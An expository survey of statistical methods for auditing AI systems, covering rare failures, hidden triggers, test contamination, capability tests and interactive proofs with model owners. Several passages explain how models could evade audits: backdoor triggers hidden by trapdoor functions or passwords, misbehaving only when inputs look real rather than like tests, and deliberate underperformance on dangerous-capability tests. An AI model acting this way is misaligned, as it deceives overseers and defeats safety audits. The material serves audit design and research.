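Suppose a chatbot answers every request safely except one, to which it replies with working instructions for a weapon. If that request comes up once in ten million conversations, the chatbot's distance from perfect safety is 0.0000001, because distance measures the share of behaviour that would have to change. A tolerant test with any realistic inner threshold must pass this chatbot. If the inner threshold is zero, the chatbot falls in the promise gap, so the test may pass or fail it.

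A regulator may care more about the worst reply than about the average one, and the gap between the two grows as a system answers more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, this chatbot would give out the instructions 100 times a day.

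### Making rare failures count

One repair is a stricter outer threshold. By the zero-failure rule, excluding a failure rate of one in ten million with 95% confidence takes about 30 million clean replies. In general, showing at the same confidence level that N uses will produce less than one failure on average takes about 3N clean replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test on a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

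The auditor could instead weight failures by severity, though someone would have to choose the weights. If a catastrophic reply counts as much as 100,000 ordinary harmful ones, the chatbot's weighted harm rate is 1%, which may well exceed the limit. But weighting doesn't make the catastrophic reply easier to find. A million queries will usually give an estimate of zero, and if the reply turns up once, the estimate jumps to 10%. Estimating the weighted rate to within half its value takes about 150 million queries.

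A third repair is to concentrate the audit distribution on risky inputs. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns weapons, and the auditor is sure the failure can only occur there. If the failure rate among those requests is one in 10,000, about 30,000 queries are enough to look for it. The auditor then divides the measured rate by 1,000 to get the rate in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of stratified sampling for future versions of their tests. This method cannot detect failures outside the risky category, and the correction requires knowing how common that category is.

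Without the correction, the results can be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI has a set of safety tests built from prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one GPT-5 model to the next. The test prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A random sample of real conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

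#### Approaching severe failures in stages

If failures vary in severity, the auditor can work towards the severe ones step by step. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most extreme replies. They make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the reply below the level all 100 had reached. This produces 1,000 new prompts, and they again keep the top tenth. Each round therefore reaches a level about a tenth as likely as the one before. If 23.3% of replies reach the target after three rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about one in 4,300.

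One study used 3,700 queries to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments) in response to one of the study's prompts. The same number of random prompts would produce less than one such reply on average.

This method needs a score that rises before the failure occurs, such as the length and repetition that Eshra and colleagues measured. It doesn't work for a model that is harmless except when a prompt contains one exact phrase, because no score rises beforehand. Their prompts are artificial strings generated using a second model's vocabulary, and the choice of that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the share of prompts that drove Nemotron Nano 9B past 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one choice and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates in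 real use.

#### Extrapolating from smaller tests

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a test too small to contain any. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful reply rather than recording whether one occurred. In most of their experiments they calculate this from the model's own output probabilities, which a chatbot's ordinary interface may not reveal. Nearly all the probabilities of a harmful reply are tiny, but the largest ones grow predictably with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the largest probability by a roughly constant factor.

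Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of e⁻¹², or about six in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.6%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but far too coarse to determine which side of a limit a system is on. They based each forecast on the ten largest values in the sample and assumed that rarer queries follow the same trend. This method can't predict a failure that occurs only on inputs unlike any in the sample.

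### Behaviour that is rare in testing and common in use

A failure can also be rare in the audit but common in use. Srivastava studies models with a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the model to harmful behaviour. Even without deceit, the trigger can appear less often in the audit than in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers seldom tested in snow, but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

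For an auditor who draws n inputs at random from the audit distribution, the proof uses the two-point method. It compares the model with a safe twin that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. All n inputs miss the trigger with probability at least (1−t)ⁿ, and then the replies can't help the auditor tell the two apart. But their harm rates in use differ by at least uh. So for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate of the harm rate in use is at least

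(uh/4)(1−t)ⁿ.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 20% of real requests, and the model's reply is harmful exactly when the trigger is present. An auditor who sends 10,000 random test inputs has a 90% chance of never including the trigger. The lower bound on the expected error is about 4.5 percentage points, however the auditor analyses the replies. The error would usually be larger, because after 10,000 harmless replies most auditors would report a harm rate near zero, when the rate in use is 20%. The auditor needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

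The audit distribution is at fault here, since 14 requests drawn from real use would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. The total variation distance between the audit distribution and real use is at least u − t, or almost 0.2, which is large enough for the harm rates to differ by 20 points.

#### Auditors who choose their queries

An auditor who suspects snow can test the car in snow. To make choosing queries useless, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same chance t of meeting it, whatever the auditor has learned from earlier replies. The expected error is then at least

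(th/4)(1−nt).

This bound contains t where the first one had u. With the numbers above, it is about 0.0002 percentage points, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the first, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare for users as it is for the auditor. A harm rate of one in 100,000 doesn't break a 1% limit, so this result is worrying only if the harm is catastrophic.

A trigger can be common in use and still hidden from an auditor who can try any input only if somebody holds a secret. Srivastava assumes a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input consists of a message and a tag, and the trigger is present if applying the function to the tag gives the message. Whoever runs the system in use has the key and uses it to attach the right tag to every message, so u is 100%. An auditor without the key has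 a negligible chance of finding a matching pair with any feasible amount of computation. The strongest claim about black-box audits therefore depends on this assumption, which is standard but unproved.

It also requires that the auditor can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise they could pick a tag, work out its message, and set off the trigger. Given that restriction, it would be simpler and nearly as effective to attach a long random password to every real request. An auditor would have no realistic chance of guessing it, and no cryptographic assumption would be needed. In both cases someone has to mark the real inputs, so these results describe fraud or sabotage. Srivastava notes that they concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

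#### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the model's internals can train a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to contain the trigger. Its quality can be summarised by J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as for an AI grader. Srivastava gives

18 ln(12/δ) / (J²e²)

as a sufficient number of inputs, from real use and from the audit distribution alike, to estimate the harm rate in use to within e. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, with δ at 5% and e at one percentage point, this is about 1.5 million of each.

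The value of t matters even though the formula doesn't contain it, because the auditor has to learn from test inputs how harmful the triggered replies are. If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000, only about one flagged input in 11,000 contains it. Srivastava's correction for false flags doesn't account for this. If triggered replies are always harmful and other replies never are, the correction gives a harm rate of about 0.01% for the triggered replies instead of 100%. The stated number of inputs is therefore too small when triggers are rare in testing.

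The procedure also requires inputs from real use, and an auditor who has those usually doesn't need a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the auditor can estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point by sending about 18,400 of these inputs to the model and scoring the replies. A probe is more useful when the replies are hard to score.

### Testing on real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. They remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the results are used to predict how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grader measures the rates in actual conversations to show how accurate the predictions were.

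Realistic inputs also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and recognising one could itself act as a trigger. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. If a model misbehaved only when a conversation looked real, the trigger would appear in about 1% of test inputs and 95% of real ones. A model that can tell the difference may not act on it, but the gap between these rates is the kind Srivastava describes. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

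The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search in 1.7 conversations per 100,000, and found that it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live service. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they usually did better where rates had changed substantially.

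An error of a factor of two is larger than the promise gap in an audit with thresholds of 1.2% and 2%. Drawing inputs from real use removes the largest source of error, but the audit still isn't accurate enough to classify systems close to a limit.

An outside auditor rarely has access to such conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but public data can still be used to roughly estimate the rates.

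### When the model has seen the test

Even perfectly representative test inputs can give misleading results if the developer trained the model on them, which an auditor often can't rule out for models that learn from most of the internet. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when an auditor can still measure a model's performance. The auditor has a random sample of questions with correct answers and sees the model's output only on those questions. The developer may have had the same sample and may have built the model in any way.

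This is possible only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all use. Talwar proves this by comparing two models that both answer the sample correctly. Outside the sample, one is always right and the other is always wrong. The auditor sees identical outputs, but the models' accuracies differ by the share of real inputs that fall outside the sample. If an exam draws 1,000 questions from ten million equally common ones, a perfect score is consistent with any true accuracy from 0.01% to 100%. An owner who can fit a model to any set of answers can defeat a fairness audit in the same way.

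Contamination does no harm when the sample covers almost everything people ask. Talwar's example is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many users will ask how much a monthly pass costs. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot memorised the answer, because users only need a correct answer. Removing the question because it appears in the training data would make the audit less accurate.

Most text uses a small part of the vocabulary. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million different words, the 10,000 most common made up nearly 93% of the text. An auditor could therefore check how a speech program pronounces English words without worrying about contamination. Whole prompts are much more varied. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall under just 66 tasks, but a model that has memorised some requests to summarise a text may still fail on others.

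Contamination increases the number of samples an audit needs, even when inputs are concentrated. If k inputs cover nearly all use, the auditor needs on the order of k/α² samples to measure a score to within α, compared with 1/α² for fresh questions. For k = 100 and α = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 40,000 samples instead of 400. The larger sample guards against a developer who places the model's errors on inputs that the sample happens to under-represent.

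The auditor can test whether the inputs are concentrated by listing the most common inputs in one batch of samples and counting how many inputs in a second batch are missing from the list. Talwar uses this count to construct an upper limit on the model's error rate that holds for any distribution. If the inputs are not concentrated, the limit is still correct but too high to be useful.

#### Asking related questions

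The auditor can do better by querying the model on inputs outside the sample, even without knowing the correct answers. This requires a self-corrector, which uses the model's answers on other inputs to work out what its general method would give for a particular input.

Parity functions again provide the simplest example. Suppose the correct answer for a string of bits is 1 if the first and third bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The sample contains the string 1011, and the model correctly answers 0. To check whether the model merely memorised this answer, the auditor picks a random string such as 0110, adds it to 1011 bit by bit to get 1101, and asks about both new strings. A model that follows the right rule answers 1 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 2, matching its answer for 1011. A model that memorised the sample but otherwise applies the same rule to the first and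 second bits answers 1 and 0, which add up to 1, and this mismatch reveals the memorisation.

With longer strings, the new inputs are very unlikely to be in the sample. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, a pair of answers contains an error at most 10% of the time, and the majority result over several random strings is almost always right.

The linearity test, which relies on the same identity, is not enough by itself. The memorising model follows a parity rule on nearly every input, so it would pass that test, and it would also answer everything in the sample correctly. The self-corrector detects the memorising model by comparing the model's parity rule with the known answers.

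For strings of d bits, Talwar's method needs on the order of d/α² labelled examples, which the developer may have seen, and a similar number of fresh unlabelled inputs. It also works for functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. But it requires the correct answers to follow a rule of a known type, and nobody has such a rule for open-ended questions to a chatbot. Talwar mentions a loosely related method, shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test, which other researchers found significantly lowered models' scores.

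Safety tests can have the same problem. If a developer trains a model to refuse every prompt on a published list of harmful requests, a perfect score on that list shows little about how the model responds to requests that aren't on it.

### Why capability tests are one-sided

An auditor testing for a dangerous ability hopes to find nothing, but that is the less informative result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, while a failure sets no upper bound. A model that breaks into a test computer once has shown that it can, provided it didn't memorise the solution and the grader made no mistake. If it fails, a better prompt, better tools or further training might still have let it succeed.

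Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw. The model succeeded in 5% of cases in the first published results. Another team later gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model's success rate rose to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

#### Why no sample can test "no prompt elicits it"

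The strongest safety claim about an ability is that no prompt elicits it. The corresponding property is the set of all models that never show the ability. A model that shows it on one very rare prompt lacks the property but, like the chatbot with one catastrophic reply, is so close to having it that a tester doesn't have to reject the model. Answering the relaxed question therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the original claim is true, as with strings that have an even number of ones.

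Even an auditor who chooses the prompts has to search essentially all possible prompts if the model's other replies give no clue to the one that works. There are far too many 20-word prompts alone to try them all.

A testable claim has to specify the kind of attempt and the rate of success. By the zero-failure rule, 300 independent failed attempts exclude a success rate of 1% or more for attempts of that kind. They are still consistent with a rate of 0.5%, at which 1,000 attackers making one attempt each would average five successes.

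An audit's result also depends on whose attempts the auditor samples. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse by people, if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out the ability. Testers can gain this advantage by using a version of the model that has had no safety training, or by training the model for the task. They lose it if attackers steal the model or the owner publishes its weights. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats.

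#### The effect of the budget

Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on how many tokens it may use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which leading models attempted the same tasks with different token budgets. In a set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had budgets of ten million tokens or more. Models completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only with budgets of at least 30 million tokens.

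Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. If a laboratory compares such a score with a capability threshold, a test that was too short may lead it to conclude wrongly that the model is below the threshold.

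Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. In *HealthBench*, a set of medical tasks, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed in one benchmark, yet a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate. So when a model runs out of tokens and fails, an auditor can't assume that it would have succeeded with more.

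A score that stops rising as the model is given more tokens does not prove that the model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test procedure may prevent further gains, for example by giving the model no opportunity to use the extra tokens well. A plateau is better evidence than a single score, but only for the procedure that produced it.

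#### Deliberate underperformance

Testing for an ability by queries assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model could recognise a test for a dangerous ability and do badly on purpose. An auditor with black-box access would see the same failures as from a model without the ability, and repeating the test would only produce more of them. Training the model on correct solutions may bring out what it was holding back, but people can write those solutions only for tasks they can do themselves.

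## Audits in which the model owner supplies evidence

In the audits described so far, the auditor does all the testing and the model owner at most answers queries. But the owner gains from a favourable verdict and often has far more computing power and staff than the auditor. The owner could do most of the testing if the auditor had a reliable way to catch false results.

An interactive proof of proximity provides one. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, developed these protocols for checking computations done by an untrusted server. In an audit, the owner claims that the system has some property, the two sides exchange messages, and the auditor makes a few queries before giving a verdict. Couteau and colleagues use a tolerant version with two guarantees:

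- If the system is within ε₁ of the property and the owner follows the protocol, the auditor passes it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the system is farther than ε₂ from the property, the auditor fails it with probability at least 2/3, whatever the owner does. This holds even if the owner has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the system.

A good system may still fail if its owner makes mistakes in the evidence.

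### Earlier proof systems

Rothblum and colleagues showed that about √n queries are enough to verify a very broad class of properties of n-bit inputs. They also found much more efficient protocols for a few problems, including majority.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied the idea to claims that a model is nearly as accurate as the best model in some class. They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning. An auditor can easily estimate a model's own error rate, but whether a rate of 15% is good depends on what other models in the class can achieve. The owner can help by pointing to data that every model in the class must partly get wrong. Suppose the class consists of lending rules that approve everyone above some credit score. If 10% of applicants had low scores and repaid, and another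 10% had higher scores and defaulted, any cut-off misjudges at least 10% of applicants. The auditor only has to check those two shares.

For a class of rules that combine d cut-offs, evidence from the model owner reduces the number of samples the auditor needs from about d to about √d. For another class, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that verifying the model takes about as many samples as learning it from scratch.

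*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) studies proofs about unknown distributions. If an unaided test needs s samples, the length of a written proof multiplied by the number of samples the auditor still draws must be at least on the order of s. A written proof doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to test uniformity, because there is only one uniform distribution over n outcomes and describing it tells the auditor nothing new. An exchange of messages can achieve an exponential saving for some properties, but only if the auditor keeps some random choices secret. If the auditor reveals each choice immediately, the saving is at most quadratic.

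Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, trace this line of research from Chiesa and Gur to later work by Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum. In *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, Herman and Rothblum ask whether an honest prover can produce such proofs in a reasonable time. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) accepts a weaker guarantee, which holds only against provers who can't break collision-resistant hash functions, a standard cryptographic tool. Couteau and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Herman and Rothblum that useful proofs are impossible for uniformity and many other natural properties if the honest prover also has only a limited number of samples. Couteau and colleagues avoid this obstacle by counting the resources needed to obtain inputs separately from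 those needed to run the model and score its replies.

### A spot-checking audit

Suppose an owner claims that a chatbot gives useful replies to 80% of requests. The auditor must accept the claim if it is right to within one percentage point and reject it if it is off by more than three, so the promise gap g is 0.02. Couteau and colleagues describe a simple protocol:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² requests from the audit distribution and sends them to the owner.
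2. The owner runs the model on every request, scores each reply as useful or not, and returns the full list of scores.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the list's average is too far from 80%.
4. Otherwise, the auditor picks about 1/g entries at random, runs the model on those requests, scores the replies, and rejects the claim if any score differs from the owner's.

The sample is large enough that its rate of useful replies is close to the true rate, so if the claim is false, the owner can pass step 3 only by falsifying part of the list. The auditor chooses which entries to check after receiving the list, so the owner can't confine the false scores to entries the auditor won't check.

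Ignoring constants, the auditor makes 50 evaluations and the owner 2,500. With constants included, a sample of about 87,600 requests has a rate within half a percentage point of the true rate with 97.5% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose step 3 rejects any average more than 1.5 points from 80%. If the sample is that accurate, an owner whose claim is off by more than three points has to falsify more than 1% of the entries to pass. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule, the auditor has a 97.5% chance of catching this with 368 checks. A claim that far off therefore passes at most 5% of the time.

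An unaided auditor would need about 15,000 evaluations for the same gap and error probability. The owner's help reduces the auditor's evaluations by a factor of about 40, but the owner makes nearly six times as many evaluations as an unaided auditor would.

No protocol can work with far fewer than 1/g checks. To prove this, Couteau and colleagues start with a model for which the claim is true and change its behaviour on a randomly chosen fraction 1.5g of inputs. The owner of the changed model can send the same messages as the owner of the original, so the auditor can detect the change only by checking one of the changed inputs, which takes on the order of 1/g attempts.

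#### What this does for near-boundary systems

With the owner's help, an auditor can use a much narrower promise gap. Ignoring constants, an auditor working alone can achieve a gap of about 0.02 with 2,500 evaluations. The same number of checks can achieve a gap of 0.0004 if the owner makes 6.25 million evaluations. An owner whose system is close to the limit can therefore make a finer audit possible by doing more evaluations.

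A dishonest owner can also exploit the remaining gap. In the example, an owner who falsifies one entry in 1,000 passes all 368 checks 69% of the time and can shift the reported rate by up to 0.1 percentage points. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a prover can always be slightly dishonest, so they use learning methods that tolerate a small share of false labels.

The owner's evidence reduces the auditor's work less when failures are rare, because unaided audits then need fewer evaluations. An unaided auditor needs about 1,570 evaluations to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate. An owner who claims 1% when the true rate is 2% has to hide harmful replies in about 1% of the entries. Catching this with 95% probability takes about 300 checks, a fivefold reduction, however many requests the owner evaluates. For a zero-failure rule, the owner's evidence doesn't reduce the work, since an unaided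 auditor can already exclude a 1% failure rate with 299 clean replies.

### Real requests and generated ones

In step 1, the auditor still has to collect the whole sample. This is unavoidable for requests from real users when the rate is well away from 0 and 1. An owner whose claim is false can send the same messages an honest owner would send if the claim were true, so only the auditor's own sample provides information about the population. In the example with constants, the auditor collects 87,600 requests, compared with 15,000 for an unaided audit. The protocol helps if running the model and scoring replies are expensive, but it may not be worth using if requests are hard to obtain.

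The auditor can avoid collecting the sample if a public program generates the requests. The program turns a string of random bits, called a seed, into a request, and the same seed always produces the same request. The auditor sends the owner a short recipe for a long list of seeds and generates only the requests they want to check.

| Source of requests | Requests the auditor needs | Auditor's evaluations | Owner's evaluations |
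|---|---|---|---|
| Either, without the owner's help | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Real users, with the owner's help | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Public generator, with the owner's help | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The figures are for g = 0.02, without constants.

The owner doesn't have to send the full list of scores either. In a version that Couteau and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the owner reports only the total. For each check, the auditor secretly picks one entry. The owner splits the total into totals for the two halves of the list, and only then does the auditor reveal which half contains the entry. They repeat this with that half until only the chosen entry is left, which takes 17 splits for a list of 87,600. If the total is false, at least one of the half-totals must be false too, so on average the error carries through to the final comparison.

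### When the two sides score replies differently

The rule in step 4, rejecting at the first mismatch, works only if the owner and the auditor score replies identically, which human graders don't do. If the owner's graders disagree with the auditor's on 1% of replies, an honest owner has a 2.5% chance of passing all 368 checks.

Couteau and colleagues therefore let the auditor count mismatches and compare their frequency with a cut-off. They assume that the two sides' scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of replies, and by at most γ on the rest, where scores run from 0 to 1. The average difference is then at most

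κ = ρ + (1−ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no scores, κ is the largest share of replies on which the two sides may disagree. An honest owner's mismatch rate is at most about κ. If the claim is false, the rate is at least about g − κ, because genuine disagreement can hide some of the false scores. The auditor can tell the two cases apart only if g exceeds 2κ. For example, if g is ten percentage points and κ is 3%, an honest owner's mismatch rate is at most about 3% and a dishonest owner's is at least about 7%, so a cut-off of 5% works.

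For yes-or-no scores, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work if the gap is narrower than 2κ, whatever resources the two sides have. Suppose the auditor's graders find 80% of replies useful, and the two sides may disagree on up to 5% of replies. The owner's graders might then find anything from 75% to 85% useful, and the auditor would see the same result in every case. A regulator who wants a narrow promise gap for a standard such as harmlessness may therefore have to write clearer grading instructions before paying for more tests.

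Ratings on a finer scale cause another problem, because the first version of the protocol counts a difference of 0.1 between two ratings as a mismatch one time in ten. Many small differences can therefore give an honest owner a high mismatch rate. A variant ignores differences of up to γ and counts every larger one. Couteau and colleagues give an example in which the ratings never differ by more than 0.1 and the promise gap is 0.21, which leaves a usable gap η = g − 2κ of 0.01. The number of checks is proportional to g/η² in the first version and to (ρ+η)/η² in the variant, and these expressions equal 2,100 and 100 in the example.

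The real saving is probably smaller. With the constants from the two proofs and a 5% error probability, the first version takes about 276,000 checks and the variant about 35,000, an eightfold reduction. An auditor who ignored the owner's list and scored a fresh sample could settle the same claim with about 60,000 evaluations, fewer than the first version needs. The constants may be larger than necessary, as they often are in proofs of this kind.

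### An audit set drawn by lottery

A public generator also allows many auditors to share one set of owner evaluations. Couteau and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The parties fix the model, the generator, the scoring rules, the thresholds, and a formula for turning a future lottery result into seeds.
2. The lottery takes place, and anyone can use the result to reconstruct the audit set.
3. The owner runs the model on the whole set once and keeps the replies.
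4. Each auditor checks the owner's claims with about 1/g evaluations.

A lottery is a suitable source of randomness because anyone able to rig it could profit more in other ways than by influencing an audit. Public services that regularly publish random numbers would also work.

The same set can support claims about several criteria, such as accuracy, harmlessness and parity. For k criteria, the set needs about 8 ln(2k/δ)/g² requests, where δ is the chance that the set misrepresents at least one of them. With g = 0.02 and δ = 2.5%, this is about 87,600 requests for one criterion and 147,600 for 20. The owner can reuse the model's replies, but graders must score them separately for each criterion that depends on human judgment.

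Auditors who use the same set of requests have the same sampling error. If the lottery produces an unusually easy set, every auditor will be misled in the same direction, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten audits that each use a separate set. Each auditor must also choose their spot checks privately, because if the public lottery result determined the checks, the owner would know which entries were safe to falsify.

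Goldwasser and colleagues described an earlier form of this idea, in which a prover publishes labels for a list of inputs determined by a shared random string. Anyone can later check some of the labels without contacting the prover. Sharing real requests in this way requires a trusted party to collect and publish them, which Couteau and colleagues consider a much stronger assumption than a fair lottery.

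### What has to be fixed before the audit

The guarantees protect the auditor against false scores, but the owner may mislead in other ways. For example, a model trained on the audit set can pass every spot check with honestly reported scores. The lottery must therefore take place after the owner commits to a model, and a later version needs a new draw because the old set is public. Couteau and colleagues leave changes to the model outside their framework and name them as one of the most important directions for further work.

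Cryptographic proofs can restrict the owner further by showing that it ran a stated computation as promised. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show that the result is good. A company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly on skewed data, and the proof will be valid even if the model performs badly.

The generator has to produce requests that resemble those in real use, but the protocol doesn't test whether it does. An owner who supplies the generator has an incentive to make the requests easy.

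The two sides also have to fix their grading rules in advance. The auditor assumes a limit, κ, on how much their grades will disagree. If the true disagreement exceeds κ, an honest owner may fail, or a false claim may pass because the owner's graders are more lenient than the protocol allows for. The auditor can estimate κ beforehand by having both sides grade the same replies, though this adds work to the audit.

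### Two competing parties

An auditor can do even less testing if a second party has an interest in exposing the first. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study an auditor helped by two competing parties, at least one of them honest. The auditor's main task is to choose the more accurate of two models, and each party may be promoting one of them. Their motivating example is software that predicts how proteins interact, where finding the correct answer for a single input can require an expensive laboratory experiment.

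In the simplest protocol, the auditor is choosing between two models and wants one whose error rate is within α of the better model's. The auditor draws about 1/α² inputs and sends them to both parties, who report the two models' outputs and the correct answers. If the reports agree everywhere, they must be right, because one party is honest. If they differ, the auditor checks a single disputed value, which exposes the dishonest party, and uses the other party's report for the rest. For α = 0.02, ignoring constants, the auditor needs 2,500 experiments when working alone, 50 with one untrusted party, and one with two competing parties.

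The advantage is greater when both models are very accurate. If one model is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two, an ordinary sample will usually contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues compare the models only on inputs where they disagree, and show how the auditor can use the two parties to draw a reliable random sample of those inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, the auditor can choose a model whose error rate is at most 1+ε times the better one's by looking up only one correct answer. With one untrusted party, the auditor would have to look up nearly all the correct answers.

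To make this possible, the two parties may have to examine every possible input unless they already know a lot about the models. Canetti and colleagues prove that every general protocol for this task requires an exponential amount of work. The auditor also needs to know more about the input distribution than a sample reveals. Without that knowledge, or without the ability to ask for the correct answer to a chosen input, reaching an accuracy of α takes at least on the order of 1/α samples.

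The simple protocol could also audit a failure rate. The owner and a critic, such as a competitor or a consumer group, would each grade the same replies, and the auditor would regrade one reply on which they disagreed. But this assumes every reply has one correct grade. If two honest graders can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, a single disputed reply doesn't show that either of them lied.

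If both parties lie in the same way, the auditor sees no dispute and checks nothing. Canetti and colleagues observe that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both parties act strategically, provided their goals conflict. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) are more doubtful about a related proposal, in which two AI models debate before a human judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they argue that its assumptions, that the models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, may both be unrealistic.

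Chen and colleagues show that an auditor can verify a computation that relies on many human judgments with help from only one untrusted party, provided the result stays the same when a small share ε of the judgments is wrong. In their most efficient protocol, which relies on cryptographic assumptions, the auditor needs to check only about 1/ε judgments. An audit of a failure rate meets the condition when the rate is well above or below the limit, because changing 0.1% of the scores moves the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A standard that allows no failures doesn't meet it, because one false score can hide the only violation.

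## Experiments with fairness auditors on known models

The theorems on fairness audits mostly describe worst cases. To see how auditors perform on ordinary models, researchers train a model, run it on a whole dataset and calculate its fairness gap exactly. They then give an auditor a limited number of queries and compare its answer with the known gap. Most of these experiments use small public datasets. COMPAS contains about 6,000 records of US criminal defendants. Adult and ACS contain census records, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

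### Auditing through Fourier coefficients

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) presents an early example, an auditor designed to estimate several properties without reconstructing the model or knowing what kind of model it is.

The method relies on the parity functions from the linearity test. Any yes-or-no model is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient measures how closely the model follows one parity, from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect disagreement). A model that takes a form with 40 yes-or-no fields has about a trillion coefficients, but their squares add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be as large as 0.1 in absolute value.

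The auditor finds the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It starts with all the coefficients in one set and splits them by whether each one's parity includes the first field, then the second, and so on. At each split, the auditor queries the model to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each half, and discards any half whose sum is too small. The remaining coefficients give estimates of robustness, individual fairness (whether similar people get the same decision) and demographic parity. If all inputs are equally likely and the two demographic groups are the same size, the demographic parity gap is the absolute value of the coefficient for group membership.

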